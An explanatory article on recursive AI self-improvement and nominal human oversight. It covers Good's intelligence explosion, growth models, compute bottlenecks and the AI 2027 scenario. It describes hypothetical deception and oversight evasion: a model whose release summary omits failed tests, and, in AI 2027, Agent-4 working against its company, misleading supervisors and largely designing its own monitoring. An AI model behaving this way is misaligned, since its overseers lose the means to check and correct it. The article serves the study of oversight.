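# Self-improving global AI systems under nominal human supervision

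## What the scenario says

In one possible future, artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve themselves by designing and training their own successors. They operate worldwide and do much of the world's work. Human supervision of them is nominal, meaning that it exists on paper but no longer affects what happens. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is.

An AI model is a program that acquires its abilities by training on large amounts of data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Each new model takes a great deal of research and engineering. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides this work between two roles. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide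 which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, monitor it for crashes, fix bugs and collect data. The leading companies already use their own best models for parts of both jobs, mostly the engineering.

None of the scenario's claims implies another. A company could have its models build their successors inside one closed facility, serve no outside customers, and pause for a month after each generation so staff can study the new model. It would have self-improving AI with no worldwide reach and with supervision that works. Toner and colleagues consider a more worrying version, in which AI research speeds up enormously in secret and outsiders notice little until the resulting systems start operating in the world.

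An AI system can have worldwide reach without improving itself. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a possible future in which progress stalls but today's models spread, so that a firm of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, but it is coherent. People would still design any new models, and a bank or a hospital could check a model's work as carefully as it chose. Nominal supervision requires neither worldwide reach nor self-improvement. An official in a single benefits office who signs hundreds of a scoring program's decisions a day, with no time to open a file, is a nominal supervisor even if the program has not changed in ten years.

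The scenario's claims belong together because self-improvement makes nominal supervision more likely. As AI does more of the research, Toner and colleagues expect human oversight to decline, since the process would produce less that people can read and leave them less time to read it, while competition pushes companies to move fast. They grant that researchers could, in principle, keep a close watch, so nominal supervision is not certain. How much self-improvement raises its likelihood is an empirical question.

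### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same, without people doing the work. The idea dates back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person would set off an "intelligence explosion". Anthropic uses the term for an AI system that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously, and adds that no such system exists yet and that one is not inevitable. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) concludes that AI cannot yet do so but will claim that it can.

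Distinguishing self-improvement from the ordinary use of AI tools in research is harder than it looks. Some observers of today's AI companies see the early stages of Good's loop. Toner and colleagues report that others see something closer to the move from paper to spreadsheets. Feedback alone does not show that a system is improving itself, because programmers have long used existing software to write better software, and nobody thinks that software was improving itself. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has started a project on the problem, and Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell routine development from recursive self-improvement.

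Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, offers a usable measure of autonomy based on how much output would remain without people. Without farm machinery, yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent. But if no human could do any farm work, output would fall by 100 percent, because the tractors would stand still. By this measure, the machines have no autonomy, even though they are excellent tools.

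Cotra marks three milestones in the automation of AI research. "Adequacy" is the point at which machines can make some progress without people, however slowly. At "parity", removing the machines would slow the work more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed it up. Chess has already reached this last point, if the goal is the most wins per dollar. Cotra places fully automated AI research a little beyond parity, where the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter, a figure Cotra admits is arbitrary. In April 2026 Cotra thought that AI research had probably not reached even adequacy, and that teams of AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools and running code) would get stuck within weeks if left alone. But Cotra would not have been greatly surprised to be wrong, and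 pointed out that adequacy could easily arrive unnoticed, since no company would hand its research to agents that could only just manage it.

There is a wide middle ground between the tool and the closed loop, and Anthropic expects to enter it next. In this middle ground, AI does most of the work and each generation speeds up the next, but people still set the directions and judge the results. People contribute research judgement, the ability to choose which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to give up on an idea. As long as the work needs that judgement, people are the bottleneck on its speed. They are also a check on it that nobody had to design, because the work stops when they stop. A closed loop removes that check, so any remaining supervision has to rest on rules and institutions that somebody deliberately maintains.

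### Six steps of automation

The middle ground is wide, so it helps to divide it into levels. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the progress of AI, provides a scale in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Modelled on O\*NET, a database economists use to look up the tasks that make up American jobs, the paper lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. These levels can be labelled AL0 to AL5, for "automation level". A single task, finding out why a training run keeps crashing, can illustrate all of them.

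| Step | Who does the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | People do everything | An engineer reads the error logs alone |
| AL1, marginal | AI is handy now and then, but the work stays as it was | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error code means |
| AL2, assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives, and reviews everything | A model writes a script to search the logs; the engineer checks it and runs it |
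| AL3, collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces up | The model tests the settings that the engineer picks; the engineer decides what to try next |
| AL4, leads | AI does most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer hands over the problem; the model finds the cause and proposes a fix; the engineer approves it |
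| AL5, autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | The model notices the crash, repairs the run and carries on |

The AL4 example resembles a real event. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude some text, access to the computers and little else. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two to three days.

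Epoch AI rates tasks rather than companies, and calls its ratings quite subjective. A laboratory could reach AL5 on fifty tasks and still depend on people for the ten that determine the direction of the research. Some tasks might also disappear instead of reaching AL5. Epoch AI gives the example of memos that summarize results for colleagues, which AI systems may not need if they have other ways to communicate. The average rating across the list is therefore weak evidence on whether the loop has closed.

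The upper steps matter most for supervision. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the passage from "collaborates" to "leads" as the point where AI starts to make the more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The line between AL4 and AL5 is less clear than it looks in the table. At AL4 a person approves the output, but if the approval never depends on what the output is, the task is at AL5 in practice, though formally still at AL4.

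### One system or many

"Global" is the vaguest word in the scenario. It could mean one dominant system. Anthropic describes how this might happen if a self-improving model quickly surpasses human abilities, spreads through the economy and comes to dominate it. "Global" could also mean many connected systems with different owners, which trade with one another, write one another's software and pass work along. Epoch AI's upper bound for the number of AI agents that could soon exist is nearly 2 billion, if they run on cheap models (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

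The two pictures overlap more than they seem to. Two billion agents might be copies of a handful of models, in which case a flaw in one model would appear in hundreds of millions of agents at once. Whether the world then contains one system or many depends on whether one counts agents, models or owners.

The difference between a single dominant system and a web of agents matters most when somebody wants to stop the AI. A single system has an owner with staff whose job includes approving it, while a web of agents has thousands of owners, each answerable for a part and nobody for the combined effect. Halting the web would require an agreement among them. Anthropic thinks that a meaningful pause, even among the few companies that build the most advanced models, would need several laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped.

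Greater intelligence would not quickly give an AI system worldwide reach. Anthropic concedes that even a fully closed loop of AI self-improvement would not immediately change how factories, markets or governments run. However intelligent a system is, it cannot observe the effects of taking a drug for decades until decades have passed.

### Supervision that changes nothing

Supervision is effective when the people doing it have enough understanding, time and power to change the outcome. The scenario supposes that effective supervision has been lost, which can happen in two ways. Under symbolic supervision, named people keep the formal power to approve or stop, but their decisions make no difference in practice. Under emergent supervision, no one has the job of supervising, and restraint comes only from the combined behaviour of markets, courts, voters and users, as when customers drop a product,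 a court awards damages or a government loses an election. Neither term has a settled technical meaning, and machine-learning researchers mostly use "emergent" for abilities that appear in larger models without anyone having aimed at them.

To tell nominal supervision from effective supervision in a particular case, one can check five conditions.

- Information: the supervisor can see what the system did, including whatever speaks against approval.
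- Time: the supervisor can examine it before the decision falls due.
- Competence: the supervisor can understand it.
- Power to stop: a refusal takes effect and lasts.
- Independence: neither the supervisor's evidence nor the supervisor's position depends on what is under supervision.

Supervision is nominal when a different human decision would not have changed the outcome. A long run of approvals does not show whether supervision is nominal, because a lift inspector who approves every lift for ten years may have seen only good lifts. The test is what would have happened if the inspector had refused one. The different decision must also be one that the supervisor could have reached by looking into the case, since a person who presses a working stop button at random can change the outcome without supervising anything. Supervisors need information, time, competence and independence to reach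 such a decision, and the power to stop the system for it to have any effect.

For emergent supervision, the rule has to apply to the group, because a single voter or customer almost never changes an outcome, even in a healthy democracy or a working market. The test is whether the systems would have behaved differently if most users had left or the courts had ruled the other way.

Suppose a company's current model designs and trains its successor, runs the safety tests on it, and writes a four-page summary recommending release. A manager reads the summary and approves the new model.

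She sees only what the older model selected. If it left out a failed test, because it classified the failure as minor or because both models share a flaw that neither can detect, she can't tell from the material she has. The full test records would take weeks to read, and the release is on Friday. A similar shortage of time already exists at Anthropic, where human review of code has become a bottleneck now that models write so much of it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper that proposes ways to track the trend, treats it as an open question whether human oversight of AI research can keep pace. More time might not be enough. Toner and colleagues note that researchers already struggle to fully understand the outputs of today's systems, and one Anthropic employee wrote of days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

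The manager has the power to stop, at least on paper, but how much that power matters depends on what happens after she refuses. If the older model revises its summary and sends it back on Monday, or if her superiors overrule her because a rival has just released something, her refusal causes only a short delay. The supervision fails most clearly on independence, because the older model both wrote her evidence and built the system she is judging. Milder forms of this arrangement exist today. For example, when Anthropic measures how often Claude succeeds at coding sessions, the judge is another Claude.

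So the manager's supervision is nominal. She could have kept the model in the building that Friday by refusing to sign, but she had no way to tell whether she should, and the four pages she read might well have been much the same if the model had been dangerous. The same manager could make a real decision if an outside team repeated the tests from the original records and reported directly to her, and if her refusal stood until that team was satisfied.

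Outside teams bring their own difficulties. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had a high level of access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic kept the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. METR therefore came much closer to meeting the information condition than its readers did, and a legislator who relies on the published version has to take a good deal on trust.

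Cotra's thought experiment removes people from the work, while the test of supervision keeps them there and changes their decision. The two can give different results, since one laboratory might need its researchers every day and still release whatever the summary recommends, while another might need none of them and keep a veto that works. Whether the loop of improvement closes and whether supervision fails are therefore separate questions for every case, including growth models, stories about the near future and records of how officials treat a computer's advice.

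## I. J. Good's intelligence explosion and the growth models that followed

The idea that machines might take over their own improvement began as a short argument in words, which economists later turned into equations. I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, gave an early version in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). Once people had designed a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. Good thought this could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He wrote that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving people.

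His better-known version, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), fills little more than a paragraph. It has five steps.

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
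4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good supported step 1 with an argument about cost. He thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human intellect could build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. In an earlier passage, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy quotes in a review of old forecasts, he reasoned that most of the expense would go into getting from a machine as clever as a small lizard to one as clever as a baby, and that a small percentage more would buy a baby Newton. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

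Steps 2 and 3 nearly follow from the definition, so the argument depends mostly on step 4. Suppose that a machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, which designs one 5 percent better, which designs one 2.5 percent better, and so on. Every machine improves on the last, but none is ever 25 percent better than the first. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow therefore needs a further premise, that improvements do not become too small or too slow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object to Good on this ground in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that the explosion may not happen if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input holds up the loop.

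Good himself answered a different objection, from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it would lose its job. He replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment.

People who quote Good often leave out the proviso in step 5, as an article in Gizmodo pointed out. The proviso matters a great deal for supervision because it makes human control depend on what the machine tells the people who control it. They would be in the same position as the manager who relied on the older model's four-page summary. If the machine's account of how to control it were wrong, they would need another way to find out, and Good does not offer one. He did find it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction raised the point. Even so, his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent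 machine soon.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had already described how control could fail even if machines never became cleverer than people. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he granted that people can perhaps eventually understand any machine they build. But a fast machine can finish its task long before its operators understand what it did, and by then their criticism is useless. In the same way, a car may hit a wall before its driver can react and stop it.

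Wiener could point to checkers programs that learned from past games and beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training and play. His clearest example, though, involves no learning. A factory owner programs a bottle plant for maximum output and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have switched the plant off on any day of those six months, but he lacked the information he needed to know that he should. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but send back no sense of where the limbs are, so the patient cannot stand.

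Wiener's gap between the speed of the machine and the speed of its supervisors could stay the same size for decades. If Good was right, the gap would widen with every generation of machines, at a rate that depends on the premise missing from step 4.

### A model of research that feeds itself

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, illustrates that premise with a simple example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the pair will need three months, so progress is slowing down. If it takes only three papers, they will need a month and a half, so progress is speeding up. Improvement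 gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the work needed for the next doubling grows by less than the workforce does.

The standard growth model puts this into an equation. The economist Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 for innovation in general, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software:

(dA/dt)/A = θ · E^λ · A^(−β)

A is the quality of AI software, for instance how much research a given set of chips can do when running it. The left-hand side is the growth rate of A. E is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent λ is the return to research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 41 percent. The exponent β is the rate at which ideas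 get harder to find. If β is 1, the same effort yields half the growth rate each time A doubles.

While people do the research, E grows only if laboratories hire more of them. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, E rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as good does twice as much research. Replacing E with a multiple of A gives

(dA/dt)/A = c · A^(λ−β)

where c combines the constants, including the number of chips. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and better software grows faster. If λ is smaller, better software grows more slowly. The dividing line is λ/β = 1, and at exactly that value growth continues at a constant rate.

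Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long. Starting from a first doubling of 12 months, the two cases develop like this:

| Doubling of A | Months it takes if λ−β = 0.2 | Months it takes if λ−β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 10.4 | 13.8 |
| 3rd | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| 4th | 7.9 | 18.2 |
| 11th | 3.0 | 48.0 |

The difference looks modest for the first few years. But ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, take just under six years in the accelerating case and about twenty in the slowing one.

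The accelerating case cannot continue forever. Each doubling time is shorter than the last by the same proportion, so infinitely many doublings would take a finite time, about 93 months in this example. The software would then be infinitely good. No program can do infinite work on a finite number of chips, so λ or β would have to change before then. Forethought expects the returns to research to fall as software approaches physical limits, but does not know how far those limits are above the level of the first fully automated researchers. Training time would impose a practical limit earlier. After thirty doublings, the next would take less than six days, while training a new generation of AI can take months.

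A self-improvement loop can be fast even as it slows, so knowing that the growth rate was falling would not help Wiener's factory owner. Forethought considers a case in which λ/β is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before, yet the software improves about thirtyfold in less than a year.

### Compute, experiments and Amdahl's law

The simple equation leaves out the large amount of computing power, or compute, that AI researchers need to test their ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research compute in 2024 for the final training of models it released, and 90 percent for experiments. A laboratory that suddenly had ten times as many researchers but no more chips could give each of them only a tenth as much compute.

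How much this matters depends on whether clever researchers can make up for missing chips. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider a version of the model in which compute accounts for about two thirds of research effort. If the supply of chips is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises effort by only about 26 percent, which has the same effect as cutting λ to a third of its value. In the accelerating case above, where λ is 1 and β is 0.8, this cut makes the doublings after the first take about 16.6 and 22.9 months, which is slower than in the slowing case.

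Nobody has measured this trade-off well. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but two reasonable versions of their model gave divergent results.

Experiments also take time. If a training run takes three weeks to show anything useful, even a brilliant researcher has to wait three weeks. Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the compute and time that experiments need, as they have in the past. But Cunningham and colleagues accept evidence that much past progress in algorithms helped mainly in very large training runs, and such progress would do less for a laboratory whose supply of chips had stopped growing. They also suggest that researchers may have developed methods that need a lot of compute because compute was growing so fast, and that a laboratory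 with a fixed supply might look for methods that suit small runs.

A more general limit, known to computer engineers as Amdahl's law, is that speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part took. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1−p) + p/s) times faster. For example, suppose AI can take over nine weeks of coding and analysis in a ten-week research project, but not the remaining week. If AI does its part ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 weeks, a speed-up of about 5.3. Even if AI does its part instantly, the project still takes a week.

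Suppose people spend the remaining week checking the results. That week used to be a tenth of the project. Once AI has sped up the rest tenfold, it is more than half, and it is the only part left worth cutting. As AI gets better at research, a company therefore gains more by shortening its review.

Cunningham and colleagues build the same limit into their model. They divide the training process into two parts whose costs add up, so that 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, and let AI improve only A₂. As A₂ grows, A approaches A₁ but cannot exceed it. The result is a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. They expect AI to help most where checking an answer takes few resources, as in making existing software run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing a new kind of model. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents in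 research to robots that pick only the low-hanging apples. Such robots save a lot of work, but adding more of them harvests few of the apples at the top.

The usual reply is that all these limits can move, since AI may learn to do the tenth week's work as well and money can buy more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add both effects to the growth model. Better AI raises economic output, and the extra output pays for more research. In a simple simulation where AI takes over all software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change the outcome if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The result depends heavily on that condition, and a simulation cannot show that the world will meet it. Chips also need buildings,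 electricity and permission. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects.

### How strong the loop is now

Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill of METR, with seven other economists, tried to estimate whether AI progress is already driving further AI progress. Their 2026 paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoids the term "recursive self-improvement" in its mathematics because people use it for too many different things. They instead examine when AI progress would show "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it would speed up even if nobody added more people or chips.

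The simple equation assumes that software twice as good does twice as much research. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with two links that one could measure. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- the return to research, which is λ/β;
- the increase in research effort when models become more capable;
- the increase in capability when algorithms become more efficient.

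They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They set λ/β to 1 because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort spent on improving them have both roughly tripled each year. They set the link from algorithms to capability to 6.5, based on the relation between compute and scores on the index. There is almost no evidence for the link from capability to research effort, so they calculate that it would have to be at least 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional point on the index, which is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, would therefore have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

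Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9 percent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. Staff at Anthropic later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Using 9 percent instead of 15 makes the product about 0.6, so on these numbers the loop exists but is too weak to accelerate by itself.

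This is a weak reassurance. The 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research, so the latest points are probably worth more than the early ones. The result also depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates ranging from 1.5 to 10 times a year. Replacing their figure of 3 with 10, and changing nothing else, raises λ/β to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, below their estimate of 9 percent. In a METR note of July 2026, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

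Attempts to measure λ/β directly have not settled the matter either. Epoch AI estimated it for several kinds of software, and Forethought collected the results.

| Field | Central estimate of λ/β |
|---|---|
| The whole US economy, for comparison | about 0.3 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning problems) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 |
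| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

Most of the software figures are above 1, but the chess figure, which Epoch AI trusts most, is below it. Epoch AI trusts it because the developers of the chess program Stockfish estimate the gain from each new version and count the tests they run. For the other software fields, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement and a count of the people who published research. If λ is 1, the chess figure almost exactly matches the slowing case in the table of doublings, and a value of 1.25 would match the accelerating case. The standard error of the chess estimate is 0.15, so the data cannot rule out a value above 1. For image recognition, the plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4.

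The software figures may also be too high for this purpose. Chips improved rapidly over the years these data cover, and faster chips let researchers try ideas they otherwise could not have tried. Some of the apparent return to research may therefore come from better hardware. Epoch AI concludes that explosive growth through software alone is possible, but that the data are not strong evidence for it.

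*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a quantity, much like the reproduction number of an epidemic, that shows whether each improvement leads to more or less improvement in the next generation. The speed of progress does not show whether this quantity is above its critical value. A system can pass that value before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be very fast while the system is far below it, for example because a company has hired more people. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models improved as much in a year as they once would have in two is therefore compatible with a system above or below the critical value.

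### Objections to a single machine that improves itself

The growth equation has one A, which treats all AI software as a single pool. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed about this in a long exchange of blog posts in 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" means a sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky thought that one project might build a system good enough to improve itself, and that this system could quickly leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson thought this unlikely. He expected AI to progress like the rest of the economy, through many small innovations that rivals copy, buy and build on. He thought growth might become extremely fast, but that many firms would share in it.

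If two laboratories follow the accelerating path from the table, one six months ahead of the other, and learn nothing from each other, the equation gives the leader software about 1.4 times as good as the follower's at the start. By the time the follower has completed ten doublings, the leader's software is about 4.5 times as good. On the slowing path, the ratio also starts at 1.4 but shrinks to 1.2 over the same length of time. Yudkowsky's picture therefore needs both an accelerating loop and well-kept secrets. Hanson mainly disputes the secrecy, since staff change jobs and competitors study one another's products. Companies do try to keep secrets, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's report show, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that a small technical lead could turn into a large difference in power. It is unclear how well a laboratory could guard its methods while AI agents produced new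 ones every day.

Eric Drexler goes further than Hanson and doubts that the self-improving system must be a machine with its own goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes AI as a growing collection of services that perform different tasks, including the development of new services. Improvement can then become recursive without any program rewriting itself, because the feedback loop spans the whole field. Drexler's later essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* gives the example of neural network researchers, who once had to derive by hand the formulas for training each new type of model. After software automated this step, many more people could build networks, and some of what they built became tools for further research.

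Drexler's view doesn't change the growth equation, since A can stand for the quality of ten thousand tools or of one program. It does change the outlook for control, because people can inspect, test and replace separate services one at a time. Drexler argues that they can also guide and monitor research from outside the central loop without slowing it down. If that is right, fast improvement and effective supervision are compatible. The weak point is that today's laboratories increasingly rely on a few general models, each of which does many of the jobs Drexler assigned to separate services. Even with separate services, somebody would have to watch how they behave in combination, since Wiener's factory owner could have inspected each one without learning that the market was full of bottles.

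*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. Eryk Salvaggio points out that a group of AI agents usually consists of many copies of one trained model, so the agents tend towards the same ideas and have the same blind spots when they judge one another's work. He compares this closed loop to a microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker, where the sound repeats until it is only noise. He adds that recent gains have come largely from training on tasks such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. These gains do not show that models have improved at the rest of what research requires.

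In the growth model, this argument implies that λ is low, because a million copies that all try the same experiment contribute little more than one. It is a good argument against counting each AI agent as a new colleague, but a less convincing reason why the loop must fail. AI research gets new information from outside the loop, unlike a microphone and a loudspeaker, because an experiment can come out badly even if every agent agreed that it would work. Salvaggio accepts that a system which automated variety well could improve. Cunningham and colleagues take a middle position. They think that AI might accelerate at tasks with checkable answers while its broader abilities lag behind, but that a narrow system could discover methods that close the gap.

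### Where the people are in the models

These models include people only as workers. In the diagrams of Cunningham and colleagues, human researchers are an input, like chips or data, and a shortage of them can slow progress. The diagrams include no one who reads a test result and refuses to release a model. Outside the equations, Cunningham and colleagues warn that rapid progress would leave less time for safeguards and that laws and regulators might fall behind.

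So the value of λ/β does not determine whether supervision works. Even at 0.8, people could lose control in the first year. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates that 10,000 automated AI researchers would produce around a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. A thousand people reading throughout their working hours could read about a hundred million words a day, or roughly one ten-thousandth of that output, even before the AI systems had improved at all.

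Forethought mentions that people might steer the growth rate by putting up barriers when progress seemed too fast and removing them when it seemed too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic. To do this, they would need to notice an acceleration in time and have the power to act on it, and Wiener doubted that they would. Stopping the process means setting c to zero in the equation, but nothing in the equation determines whether anyone can do that.

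## AI 2027, a scenario of symbolic supervision inside one company

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a story centred on the supervisors whom the growth models leave out. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month from 2025 until its AI systems surpass people at everything, and then gives two endings. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked on governance at OpenAI. He left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote each period as a consequence of the one before, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

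Other American companies are three to nine months behind OpenBrain, and by the autumn of 2027 a Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind. Whenever someone at OpenBrain proposes slowing down, others cite DeepCent as a reason not to.

### Four generations of AI researcher

OpenBrain trains its models to be good at AI research above all, because it expects the first company to automate research to win the race. AI 2027 measures the effect with a research multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments but excludes growth in computing power, which AI 2027 credits with about half of all AI progress. A multiplier of 10 therefore speeds up overall AI progress only about fivefold.

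| Date in the story | Model | Multiplier | What the human staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Do the research and hand over well-defined coding problems |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Each manage a team of AI agents |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Write no code, but direct the agents and choose the problems |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 10 | Mostly try to keep up; only the best still add much |
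| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | "Can barely follow along" |

In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times human speed. Research speeds up only fourfold because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns.

For a while, the staff stay useful because of their research judgement. OpenBrain finds it hard to train a model in this skill because research decisions take a long time to assess and there are few examples to learn from. By June, most of the staff can no longer contribute. Some don't realise this and do harm by micromanaging their AI teams. The best researchers still have ideas, but when they suggest one, the agents often reply at once that they tested it three weeks ago and found it unpromising. Removing all the people would still slow research by 50 percent, so OpenBrain has not yet fully automated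 its research by Cotra's standard, which allows a slowdown of less than 25 percent.

In September, the staff become unable to follow the research. A single copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person, and 300,000 copies work at about fifty times human speed, so the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. AI 2027 compares the staff to a board of directors, which has authority over work it knows only from reports.

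Until March 2027, the models reason in written English, and researchers can read a model's notes to find out why it did something. For efficiency, Agent-3 reasons in long lists of numbers that people can't read, so researchers have to ask it to summarise its own thinking. In April, people need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one day. OpenBrain gives much of the monitoring to Agent-2, which is fast enough but less capable than the model it monitors.

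Much of the scenario depends on the technological assumption that AIs will reason in a form humans can't read. AI 2027 says no leading company was known to have adopted such reasoning at the time of writing. It also says that if the first automated researchers still think in mostly honest English, the staff will notice problems much more easily, and the story should be "importantly different and more optimistic".

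### The committee's vote

In September 2027, tests suggest that Agent-4 is working against OpenBrain, and the company's safety researchers circulate a memo. A whistleblower gives the memo to a newspaper in October. Until then, hardly anyone outside the company had known which models it was using. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it took "deployment" to mean release to customers, so it never told the institute about models it used only in-house. After the leak, the American government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials.

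The safety researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is close behind. *AI 2027* has two endings, one in which the committee votes 6–4 to carry on and one in which it votes 6–4 to slow down. The AI misleads its supervisors in both endings.

The five conditions for effective supervision fail at different times.

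| Condition | When it fails | After a vote to carry on | After a vote to slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | March 2027, when the staff can no longer read the model's reasoning | Gets worse | A new model reasons in English |
| Time | April 2027, when a day's work takes several days to check | Gets worse | The new model works more slowly |
| Competence | Between June and September 2027 | Gets worse | Several dozen outside experts join |
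| Independence | September 2027, when Agent-4 handles security and much of the daily business | Agent-5 largely designs its own monitoring | Staff question isolated older copies of Agent-4 |
| Power to stop | Still intact in October 2027 | Fades from the end of 2027 | The committee uses it |

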